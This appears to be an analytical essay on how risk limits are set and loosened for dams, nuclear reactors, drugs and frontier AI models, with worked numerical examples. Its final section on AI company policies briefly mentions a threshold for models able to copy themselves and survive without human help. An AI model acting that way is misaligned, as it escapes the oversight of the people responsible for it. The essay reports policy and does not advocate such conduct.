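The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also owns its dams, but claims to judge their risk on society's behalf. Its *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), since revised, requires a dam to meet four guidelines. The dam's benefits must justify its risk, people downstream must know about the risk, those responsible must monitor and manage the dam properly, and they must keep reducing the risk where practicable.

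The US Army Corps of Engineers uses the same limit as the Bureau of Reclamation, 1 in 10,000 a year, but applies it to the death of the person most at risk rather than to the failure of the dam. If that person had an even chance of surviving a failure, a dam with a 1 in 6,000 annual chance of failing would put their risk of death at 1 in 12,000, which meets the Corps' limit, but the dam would miss Reclamation's. The Corps also sets a limit for societal risk and considers anything above it unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances, which include having no acceptable way to reduce the risk further.

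The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates hydropower dams that the federal government does not own, so its guidelines apply to private companies. According to Reclamation, the federal dam agencies all use the same basic thresholds. FERC (2020) also adopts Australian tables that help decide whether an owner has done enough when a risk is just below the tolerable limit or just above the broadly acceptable level. FERC is in a harder position than Reclamation because the owner has to pay for repairs. The private owner of Edenville Dam in Michigan resisted for years enlarging its spillways before the dam failed in 2020.

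Together, these guidelines do not cover most American dams. The federal government owns only about 4 percent of them, according to an independent panel's review of federal risk practices, published by the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (2020). State agencies are the main regulators of over 70 percent.

The Australian National Committee on Large Dams (ANCOLD) is a professional body with no power over dam owners. Its 2003 guidelines limited the annual risk of death for the person most at risk to 1 in 10,000 for an existing dam and 1 in 100,000 for a new one. The Dams Safety Committee of New South Wales, then the state's regulator, made both limits a requirement in 2006. It also required societal risk to be below 0.001 deaths a year for existing dams and 0.0001 for new ones, and lower still where reasonably practicable. Owners had to meet these requirements "for the long-term", which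 left room for delay. ANCOLD issued a new edition of its guidelines in 2022, and the state has since replaced the committee with another regulator, Dams Safety NSW, so owners may now face different limits.

### Dams that wait for repair

A dam whose risk exceeds the guidelines usually keeps operating until its owner can repair it. Reclamation sorts its dams into five priority classes, from immediate to low. Before the repair, it may lower the reservoir, monitor the dam more closely or rehearse an evacuation, but these measures need not bring the risk below the guidelines.

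In 2003 Reclamation said that it should typically reduce a risk within seven years of deciding that it needed to. A dam with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of failure has a 0.7 percent chance of failing over seven years. With 50 such dams, the chance of at least one failure in that time is 30 percent.

It is hard to say how many dams are in this position. Reclamation's guidelines do not give a count, though in 2011 the bureau expected a significant number of dams to fall into the three middle classes, from urgent to moderate priority. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) reports in its *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025) that more than 16,700 American dams would probably kill people if they failed. ASCE (2026) also reports that the country's dams are 65 years old on average and that many need repair. Neither figure shows how many dams exceed a risk target, because an old dam above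 a town may still be in good condition.

The Corps can treat the risk from a dam awaiting repair as tolerable if it has identified the necessary work and is making progress on it. If nothing is being done, the risk becomes unacceptable. This approach is reasonable because emptying a reservoir can cut off a region's water supply or flood protection. But it means the limit mostly determines which dam gets repaired first, and seldom whether a dam may keep operating.

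### Reactors: a thousandth of other risks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors that other organizations own. Under its 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbors' risk of dying in other accidents, or about one death per 2 million people a year. The same percentage applies to cancer. If cancer kills one person in 500 each year, the reactor should add no more than one cancer death per 500,000 people a year.

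Testing a reactor directly against these goals is difficult because engineers would have to estimate how often the core is damaged, how much radioactive material escapes, where the wind takes it, how quickly people leave, and how many die. The NRC therefore came to rely on limits for the first two steps. Behrens and Özcan give these as 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material.

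The limit on releases can be much stricter than the accident goal it supports. Suppose, in a simplified example, that a core is damaged once in 10,000 years, the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material one time in ten, and the release kills 3 percent of the people living closest. Their yearly risk is then 3 in 10 million, which is within the goal of 5 in 10 million. But releases would be ten times as frequent as the limit of 1 in a million allows. To meet that limit, the containment would have to hold 99 times out of 100, which would cut the neighbors' risk to 3 in 100 million.

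The NRC's safety goals concern the average risk to a person near the plant, so they are the same for a reactor in the desert and one beside a city. Reclamation's second test would be much stricter beside the city. The NRC's goals are also tied to other risks, so if deaths from other accidents halved, the accident goal would become twice as strict without any decision by the NRC. A fixed limit on core damage would not change in this way. Such limits vary between countries, and Behrens and Özcan report that the French limit is ten times stricter than the American one.

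### What the 2025 order has changed

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the White House blames an "overly risk-averse culture" at the agency for its failure to license new reactors. *Executive Order No. 14300. Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* requires the NRC to consider, along with safety, the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security. The order also cuts back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts who review the NRC's safety work, to the minimum the law requires.

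Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC until November 2026 to issue final rules. In March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rulemakings, three of them complete. The 1986 safety goals do not appear in any of the 28 titles, and nothing suggests that the NRC has changed them.

The rules that implement the goals are more likely to change than the goals themselves. In July 2026 the NRC proposed new rules on radiation protection and reactor licensing. A timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports nuclear power, showed the final radiation rule being issued on February 17, 2027, almost three months after the order's deadline. On that schedule, the old radiation rule would still be in force at the end of 2026.

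The radiation proposal would remove the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", the nuclear counterpart of ALARP. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably…'*, the NRC wants to reduce subjectivity and unnecessary burden, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that it is lowering the standard for safety. The complaint about burden has some merit, because a duty without a stopping point can make companies spend money reducing doses that are already tiny. But if the duty now keeps a worker's dose at a tenth of the legal limit, removing it would allow the dose to rise tenfold with the limit unchanged. Experience in Britain suggests that this matters, since HSE's upper limits rarely force firms to reduce risk and most reductions have to come from ALARP.

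This change mainly concerns routine doses, whereas the safety goals concern accidents. The licensing proposal relates more closely to accident risk. Nieh said in an NRC announcement that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism", meaning safety margins that the agency considers excessive. Engineers include such margins partly because their estimates may be wrong. If the NRC removes margins that turn out to be needed, the real chance of core damage could rise even though the estimated chance still met the limit.

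### Which numbers have moved

The best-known numbers have been stable, but several of the rules around them have changed.

| Limit or rule | Earlier version | Later version | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reclamation: chance of failure | 1 in 10,000 a year (2003) | 1 in 10,000 a year (2022) | Unchanged |
| Reclamation: expected deaths | 0.001 a year for each type of cause (2003) | 0.001 a year for all causes together (2011) | Stricter |
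| Reclamation: dams that could kill over 1,000 people | Required probability keeps falling as deaths rise (2003) | Never stricter than 1 in a million (2022) | Looser |
| Reclamation: time to reduce risk | Typically within 7 years (2003) | No set period (2022) | Looser |
| ANCOLD: strictest probability on its societal risk curve | 1 in a million a year (1994) | 1 in 100,000 a year (2003) | Looser |
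| NRC: safety goals | 0.1 percent of other risks (1986) | 0.1 percent of other risks (2026) | Unchanged |
| NRC: doses as low as reasonably achievable | Required | Removal proposed (2026) | Looser if adopted |

In 2003 Reclamation compared expected deaths from floods, earthquakes and normal operation separately with the guideline of 0.001 deaths a year, so a dam's total could reach 0.003. Since 2011 the total has had to meet the guideline.

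The looser limits affect the dams that could kill the most people. For a dam whose failure would kill 10,000 people, Reclamation's 2003 guideline set the limit on the probability of failure at 1 in 10 million a year. The 2022 guideline raised it to 1 in a million, which allows an average of 0.01 deaths a year, ten times as many as before. Reclamation argues that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of floods and earthquakes that rare, and that money spent on such a dam would often do more good at a more dangerous one. It also expects engineers to look harder for practicable improvements where more lives are at stake. ANCOLD argued in 2003 that it was impracticable to bring many old dams up to modern levels of safety, and that the alternative to a looser limit was to abandon them. These are serious arguments, but both organizations loosened the limit where it would have been hardest to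 meet.

The fact that the numbers have not changed does not show that a published target can withstand commercial pressure. Reclamation and the Corps have no competitors, and a dam that misses its target usually stays open, so nobody has much to gain by challenging the target. In nuclear power, the strong push to build more reactors has put pressure on the binding rules rather than on the goals. The changes are at least visible, since anyone can compare Reclamation's editions and see that the seven-year period is gone.

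Risk estimates can also change while the limit stays the same. Until 2011 Reclamation called for expedited action when expected deaths exceeded 0.01 a year. It dropped that category partly because several estimates in this range had fallen significantly after engineers examined the dams in more detail. The first estimates may well have been too pessimistic, but dams with low first estimates are less likely to be re-examined, so re-examination corrects pessimistic errors more often than optimistic ones.

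Reclamation's experience is also some evidence that people can come to treat a published number as more binding over time. The people who wrote its original guidelines warned against using them as rigid criteria, but new staff later did just that. They recommended action on dams just above the line and none on dams just below it, and ranked repairs by sorting the estimates in a spreadsheet. In 2011 the bureau reversed this by requiring a written argument for every decision, which gave managers more freedom to act on a dam below the line or take no action on one above it.

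## Medicines: a regulator weighs benefit against risk case by case

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA decides drug by drug and accepts far more risk from some drugs than from others. It has no general risk limit like the dam agencies' 1 in 10,000 a year.

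### How the FDA decides

Congress required accurate drug labels in 1906 and evidence of safety in 1938, according to a short history in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026). Since 1962 companies have also had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Such a study typically assigns patients at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or older treatment, so that researchers don't credit the drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The FDA usually took the law to require at least two such trials.

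Every drug has side effects, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients named on the label. Under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), reviewers record their reasoning in a table with four rows: the disease, the existing treatments, the benefit, and the risk along with ways of managing it. In each row they set out the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions. They then write an overall judgment, without using scores or a formula to reach it.

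The company runs the trials and so produces the estimates, while the FDA checks them and decides how much risk to accept. Behrens and Özcan find the same division of labor in other safety-critical industries. The FDA can also approve a drug with conditions, such as a prominent warning, a narrower group of patients or further studies after the drug goes on sale.

### Why one number fits badly

Suppose a drug causes fatal liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people who take it. If it treats a cancer that kills 80 percent of patients within a year, and lowers that to 70 percent, then out of 10,000 patients about 1,000 more survive the year and one dies of liver failure. If it treats hay fever, it kills one patient in 10,000 and saves nobody, and safer drugs are available. Any fixed limit on the risk of fatal liver failure would either allow both uses or ban both, because the risk is the same.

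Patients accept a drug's risks to get its benefits, so a regulator weighs the two together. By contrast, a regulator can assess the risk to people living near a chlorine tank on its own, because they get little benefit from the tank. The FDA tolerates less risk from a drug when safer treatments exist or when healthy people will take it to prevent a disease. It tolerates more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no other treatment.

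Benefit and harm can still fall on different patients. The FDA weighs benefit and risk for the intended patients as a group, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would choose to take. It is likely to refuse if the benefit is modest for most people, the harm is serious, and doctors can't tell in advance who will do well. If doctors can tell, the agency can approve the drug for those patients alone. For opioid painkillers, it also counts the harm to people who misuse the pills without ever having been prescribed them.

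Because the FDA judges drugs case by case, a loosening of its standards is harder to see than a change in a dam agency's published limit. The FDA could accept somewhat more liver failures from this year's drugs than from last year's without changing its guidance. But it publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves, so outsiders can at least count the trials behind each one.

### Impurities: a limit where the patient gains nothing

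Drug regulators do set numerical limits for impurities, which carry a risk but don't benefit the patient. The M7 guideline covers impurities that can damage DNA. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry write common technical guidelines. For most of these impurities, M7 allows 1.5 micrograms a day in a drug taken for life. Toxicologists derived this limit by extrapolating in a straight line from high doses that caused tumors in animals, and it corresponds to a 1 in 100,000 lifetime risk of cancer.

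Spread over 70 years, that risk is about 1 in 7 million a year, a seventh of the risk of death that Britain's HSE considers broadly acceptable. The risk of death is lower still if some of the cancers are curable. Patients who take a drug for a month or less may have 120 micrograms of the impurity a day. Spreading the lifetime dose over 30 days would allow almost 1,300, so the short-term limit is about ten times stricter than the guideline's own linear assumption about dose and risk requires. M7 does not cover drugs for advanced cancer, where a small chance of another tumor decades later matters little.

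Nitrosamines, a group of impurities that includes some very potent carcinogens, have their own much lower limits. In 2021 Pfizer recalled varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, after finding a nitrosamine in the tablets. The FDA's limit for that impurity was 37 nanograms a day. To avoid a shortage, the agency temporarily let manufacturers distribute tablets containing up to 185 nanograms, five times the limit.

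If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, taking 185 nanograms of the contaminant a day for 70 years would give 5 people in 100,000 cancer. A usual course of varenicline lasts only 12 weeks, about one three-hundredth of that time, so the added risk is about 1 in 6 million. Smoking kills up to half of people who never quit, so almost any smoker who wanted to quit was better off with the contaminated tablets than with none. The FDA relaxed its limit openly and gave its reason.

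The case still shows that the limit is weakest where a company has the fewest competitors. The FDA can easily enforce it against one of ten suppliers, because the other nine can make up the lost supply. When only one or two companies make a drug, enforcing the limit may leave patients without treatment.

### Diabetes drugs: a cap that came and went

The FDA also set a numerical cap on the extra heart risk a new diabetes drug might carry. Companies had long won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, although many people with diabetes die of heart disease. In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled the results of 42 trials and linked rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, to a 43 percent increase in the odds of a heart attack. The FDA responded in December 2008 with guidance that set the cap.

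The cap applied to the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the new drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. Because any trial estimates this ratio with some error, the FDA looked at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. The upper end had to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was above 1.3, the company had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

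How strict this is depends on the number of heart events, D. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√D, and the upper bound lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. A company whose drug adds no risk will want at least a 90 percent chance of passing, which requires a further margin of 1.28 standard errors. The two margins add up to 3.24 standard errors, so the logarithm of the cap must be at least 3.24 × 2/√D, and D must be at least about 42 divided by the square of that logarithm.

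| Cap on the upper bound | Heart events needed | Patient-years, if 2 percent have an event each year | Highest estimate that passes | Chance of passing for a drug that raises heart risk by 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (before approval) | 122 | 6,100 | 1.26 | 44 percent |
| 1.3 (after approval) | 611 | 30,550 | 1.11 | 2.5 percent |

Meeting the stricter cap requires five times as many events as meeting the first, which means following roughly 10,000 patients for three years. Applying it before approval would have kept every new diabetes drug off the market for years. The FDA chose instead to let some risky drugs through for a while. A drug that raised heart risk by 30 percent had nearly an even chance of meeting the first cap.

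In 2020 the FDA issued draft guidance that dropped both caps and asked instead for wider testing before approval, including at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug. By then companies had run many of the large trials and had not found the increase in heart attacks and strokes that the FDA had feared. Some drugs protected the heart. In a 2015 trial, empagliflozin cut deaths from cardiovascular disease by 38 percent. Saxagliptin, however, increased hospital admissions for heart failure. It still met the cap because the main heart-risk measure did not include those admissions.

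The regulator loosened the rule by dropping the caps, but it did so based on evidence the rule had produced, which is a much better justification than the cost of compliance alone. But companies now have less reason to run the kind of trial that revealed both empagliflozin's benefit and saxagliptin's harm, and a drug that works in a new way may not be as safe as the earlier ones.

### Companies pay for the review

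Before 1992 taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies pay fees to the FDA, which uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. The usual target is now ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. The median review took 26.6 months before the act and 9.9 months after a further law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

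A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and the agency can meet a deadline by rejecting the drug. The fees therefore don't directly reward approval, but they do make the agency dependent on the industry. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in a history of drug regulation since 1983, report that average annual fees rose from $66 million in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017, and that by 2018 they paid about 80 percent of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs. Some statistical studies suggest that drugs approved just before a deadline have had more safety problems.

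The arrangement expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its commitments with the industry before Congress renews it. Few other regulators have to negotiate so regularly with the companies they oversee. The current arrangement runs until September 2027, and Congress was already considering the next one in July 2026, when Hwang (2026) submitted proposals to a House subcommittee in *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*.

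These talks have covered how the FDA weighs benefit against risk, as well as speed. The agency's work on its benefit-risk table began with commitments in the fifth fee agreement, according to the FDA's *Enhancing Benefit-Risk Assessment in Regulatory Decision-Making*. Companies wanted to know how the agency made these judgments, and patients and doctors gain from knowing too. In 2012 Congress also required a structured framework but specified that it did not change the criteria for approval.

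### Fewer trials for each drug

As reviews became faster, the FDA gained several ways to speed up promising drugs. Priority review shortens the deadline for the FDA's decision. Fast track and breakthrough status give companies more help from the agency during development. Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, such as a tumor's size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA used this route for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021.

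These programs were meant for serious diseases with poor treatments, but they now cover most new drugs. In *Use of US Food and Drug Administration Expedited Drug Development and Review*, FDA staff (Monge, Sigelman and colleagues, 2022) report that the share of approvals using at least one of them rose from 42.3 percent in 2008 to 74.5 percent in 2021. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than half of the drugs approved between 1980 and 2022 benefited from a special route that did not require them to address an unmet need or improve on existing treatments.

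The evidence behind each approval also changed. In *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020) read the agency's reviews of 273 new drugs from three periods and identified the pivotal trials, the trials each approval mainly relied on.

| | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals with at least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
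| Approvals resting only on trials without a comparison group | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| Pivotal trials measuring a clinical outcome, such as death | 43.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% |
| Median patients per pivotal trial | 277 | 404 | 467 |
| Median length of a pivotal trial, in weeks | 11 | 16 | 24 |

The first three rows point to weaker evidence and the last two to stronger evidence. Trials became fewer but larger and longer, and the total number of patients in the trials supporting a typical approval did not change significantly.

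Part of the change comes from the kinds of drugs companies now develop. Cancer drugs rose from 11 to 27 percent of approved uses and drugs for rare diseases from 13 to 38 percent, and second trials are often hard to run for both. Zhang and colleagues also found that outside the special programs, the share of trials that assigned patients at random was 96 to 98 percent in the first and last periods and 88 percent in the middle one. Within the programs, it fell from 81 to 67 percent. So the FDA sent more drugs through routes with lower demands, and the evidence in those routes also became weaker, rather than the FDA simply lowering its demands for every drug.

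The trend has continued. Narayan and colleagues found that the average number of studies per approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69.4 percent of new drugs relied on a single trial. The actual fall was probably less steep. They found three or more studies behind 59 percent of the drugs approved in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues found two or more pivotal trials behind only 53 percent of approvals at about that time, so the two teams must have counted different things. Narayan and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their data what caused the decline.

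### One trial becomes the default

A 1997 law let the FDA accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory studies of how the drug works. In February 2026 the agency's commissioner and the head of its biologics center announced that this would become the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) argues that scientists now understand disease well enough to judge a drug by more than repeated trials. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years, so dropping one would bring drugs to patients sooner and more cheaply.

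They concede that two trials guard better against luck than one. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one standard trial but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. The effect on patients depends on how many of the drugs that companies test work. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 tested drugs work, and each standard trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works.

| Requirement | Working drugs approved (of 100) | Useless drugs approved (of 900) | Share of approved drugs that are useless |
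|---|---|---|---|
| One standard trial | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| Two standard trials | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| One trial, 1.9 times as large, with a stricter pass mark | 90 | 0.6 | 0.6% |

If half of the drugs tested worked, only 2.7 percent of those approved on a single standard trial would be useless. Prasad and Makary in effect assume that modern drugs are closer to this case, and confirmatory evidence should help by weeding out poor candidates. The last row of the table also supports them, because one large trial can protect against luck as well as two ordinary ones and miss fewer good drugs. But to get that protection, the FDA would have to make the pass mark about 40 times stricter, which the new default doesn't require.

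A second trial also protects against mistakes that a larger single trial would repeat, such as an outdated comparison treatment or side effects that reveal who is taking the real drug. Prasad and Makary reply that two badly designed trials are no better than one, and that reviewers will look more closely at a single trial. The first point is true but supports good trials rather than fewer trials, and they offer no evidence for the second. They also argue that defaults strongly influence people and institutions, which suggests that FDA reviewers may ask for a second trial less often even when they need one.

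Fewer trials can mean less evidence about side effects too. If 1,500 people take a drug before approval, a harm affecting 1 in 1,000 users has a 22 percent chance of not appearing. If only 750 take it, the chance is 47 percent.

The FDA followed in June 2026 with draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Under the draft, a company relying on one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence, such as trials of closely related drugs, or a "highly persuasive" result. The agency may set a stricter pass mark when there was little reason to expect the drug to work, and a looser one for some serious diseases. It may also ask for larger or additional trials to check safety. The draft is therefore more careful than the February announcement, and the law itself has not changed. But Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised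 Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA could end up having to justify requiring a second trial, whereas companies once had to justify omitting it.

International competition may have played a part. The draft is part of Operation TrialBlazer, a government program to speed up clinical research in the United States. A country that asks for less evidence may attract more research. British chemical companies raised a similar concern when they warned that strict limits would lose them business abroad. But the FDA gives scientific reasons, and approvals based on one trial were common long before the program began.

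The agency has also begun to offer much faster reviews. In October 2025 it named the first nine recipients of its national priority vouchers, promising them a decision in one to two months. Representative Jake Auchincloss complained to the commissioner that nobody outside the agency could see how it had chosen the recipients. A company may lose months of sales if a rival gets a voucher, so every company has a reason to court the officials who choose when it can't see how they do so.

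### Policy by journal article

The FDA announced the one-trial default in a medical journal, four months before it issued the draft guidance. *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026) lists it among several major policies that the agency introduced this way. Guidance normally starts as a draft open to public comment. In a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), Representative Diana DeGette complained that researchers no longer knew what was official policy.

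Some of these policies were stricter. Fierce Biotech reported in *FDA steers cancer CAR-T developers toward randomized superiority trials in policy shift* that the FDA planned to make developers of many CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells against cancer, show that the therapies work better than existing treatments. According to DeGette, the agency also reversed its position on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanded a new trial that advocates and scientists considered unethical. An official with wide discretion can quickly tighten or loosen a standard, and either change hurts companies that invest for ten years at a time.

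Makary resigned in the spring. In July 2026 his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, backed away from some of the policies announced in journals, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. The one-trial policy was already supported by draft guidance by then. Diamantas is now leaving, and Sara Brenner will run the agency as interim head, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*.

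### Was the old standard too strict?

A regulator can also do harm by refusing a drug that works. Patients who die waiting for such a drug seldom know that it could have saved them, whereas people harmed by a bad drug can be identified and can sue. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, and some of the loosening since 1992 may have corrected that.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They then calculated the approval threshold that would minimize the total expected harm for each disease. A standard trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, they found that the best threshold would raise that chance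 to between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, it would lower the chance to between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the usual standard.

These results support the FDA's practice of applying different standards to different diseases, but not a lower standard for all of them. The FDA accepts more uncertainty for life-threatening diseases without good treatments, and reports that many patients with these diseases would accept less certainty in return for earlier access.

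The figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. With a 25 percent pass mark and the same 1,000 drugs as before, nearly all of the 100 that work would pass a standard trial, but so would 225 that don't, so about 70 percent of approved drugs would be useless. Approving them might still be worthwhile if patients had time to try one after another, but people with pancreatic cancer rarely do. Each useless drug also brings side effects and may take the place of one that works. Later trials could show which drugs work, but once a drug is on sale, patients have little reason to join a study in which they might get a placebo.

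## AI: capability thresholds that companies set for themselves

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves how dangerous a model may become before they add safeguards or hold it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023. In a post explaining a major rewrite of that policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. California and New York have since begun to require such policies by law, but each company still chooses its own limits.

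AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which tie stronger safeguards to what a model can do. They cannot estimate risk the way a chemical engineer does for a reactor, because nobody has decades of records on how often AI-assisted attacks happen or how often safeguards stop them.

### From a threat to a safeguard

A company begins with a threat pathway, the chain of events through which its model could cause a disaster. Suppose a criminal gang without skilled hackers asks a model to find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a power grid. The model finds one and writes a program to exploit it, and the gang uses the program to black out a region. The gang could have done everything except the skilled work, so the company uses a written description of that work as its threshold.

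OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal.

Staff then test the model with automated benchmarks and with harder trials run by experts. The results are seldom conclusive, so somebody has to judge whether the model has the ability described. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, because a model that can break into secure systems could do damage before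 the company releases it.

A mistake at any point can make the rest of the process ineffective. If the company overlooks a pathway to harm, it will not set a threshold for that pathway. If testers give a model poor tools or too little time, it may fail a test that it would pass in the hands of a determined attacker. Anthropic originally guarded against this by requiring a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold, but dropped the figure in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a specific number.

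### What a threshold leaves out

A capability threshold determines when a company adds safeguards, but not how much risk is acceptable once they are in place. Suppose 100 gangs a year would attack the grid if a model could do the skilled part. If the company's safeguards stop 99 percent of them, and one in 50 of the remaining attempts causes a disaster, there would be an average of one disaster every 50 years. With the same model, threshold and safeguards, 1,000 gangs a year would cause one every five years. The rate would also be one every five years with 100 gangs if the safeguards stopped only 90 percent of them.

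Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. They recommend that companies define a risk threshold first, use it to set the capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A company that follows this advice has to say whether a given rate of disasters, such as one every 50 years, would be acceptable, which it could avoid by setting only capability thresholds.

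Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, gives some indication of severity but none of likelihood. One threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks a developer that reaches this threshold should make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe. Anthropic quantifies neither phrase, and concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

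The policy also requires Anthropic to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The FDA considers a similar question for each drug, but the FDA makes the final decision rather than the company that profits from the drug.

### A promise to pause, with exceptions

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modeled on the way laboratories handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before those were ready. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

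In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy, keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but widening the exception. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

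In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. It downgraded another, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. It also allowed six months of improvements to a finished model between full assessments, up from three, arguing that the shorter interval had forced its staff to test often rather than thoroughly. This is reasonable, but a model can change a good deal in six months.

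A smaller revision on May 14, 2025 is more relevant to commercial pressure. Anthropic had promised that under its third safety level, ASL-3, it would protect its models' weights against theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. After the revision, this protection no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month.

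Anthropic reasoned that a would-be bioweapon maker is more likely to trick the public version of a model into helping than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This may well be right, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just before it was due to apply, much as the dam agencies relaxed their limits for the dams that would have been hardest to bring within them.

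### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, no longer contains an unconditional commitment to pause. For each threshold, it lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the second list if other companies do not.

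For a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, for example, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 ones. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get dangerous help from the model or steal it. Meeting that standard would probably require security that could withstand most governments' hackers. Such a gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendation would have been a reason to stop under the old policy, but the new one requires Anthropic to describe the gap in a public risk report every three to six months.

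One of Anthropic's three reasons for the change is that its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, but found that its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act.

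Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements alone. The research organization RAND has described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have solved the problem by defining its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy. An open retreat is better because outsiders can compare the two versions of the policy, whereas they might never have noticed that a safety level had quietly become easier to meet.

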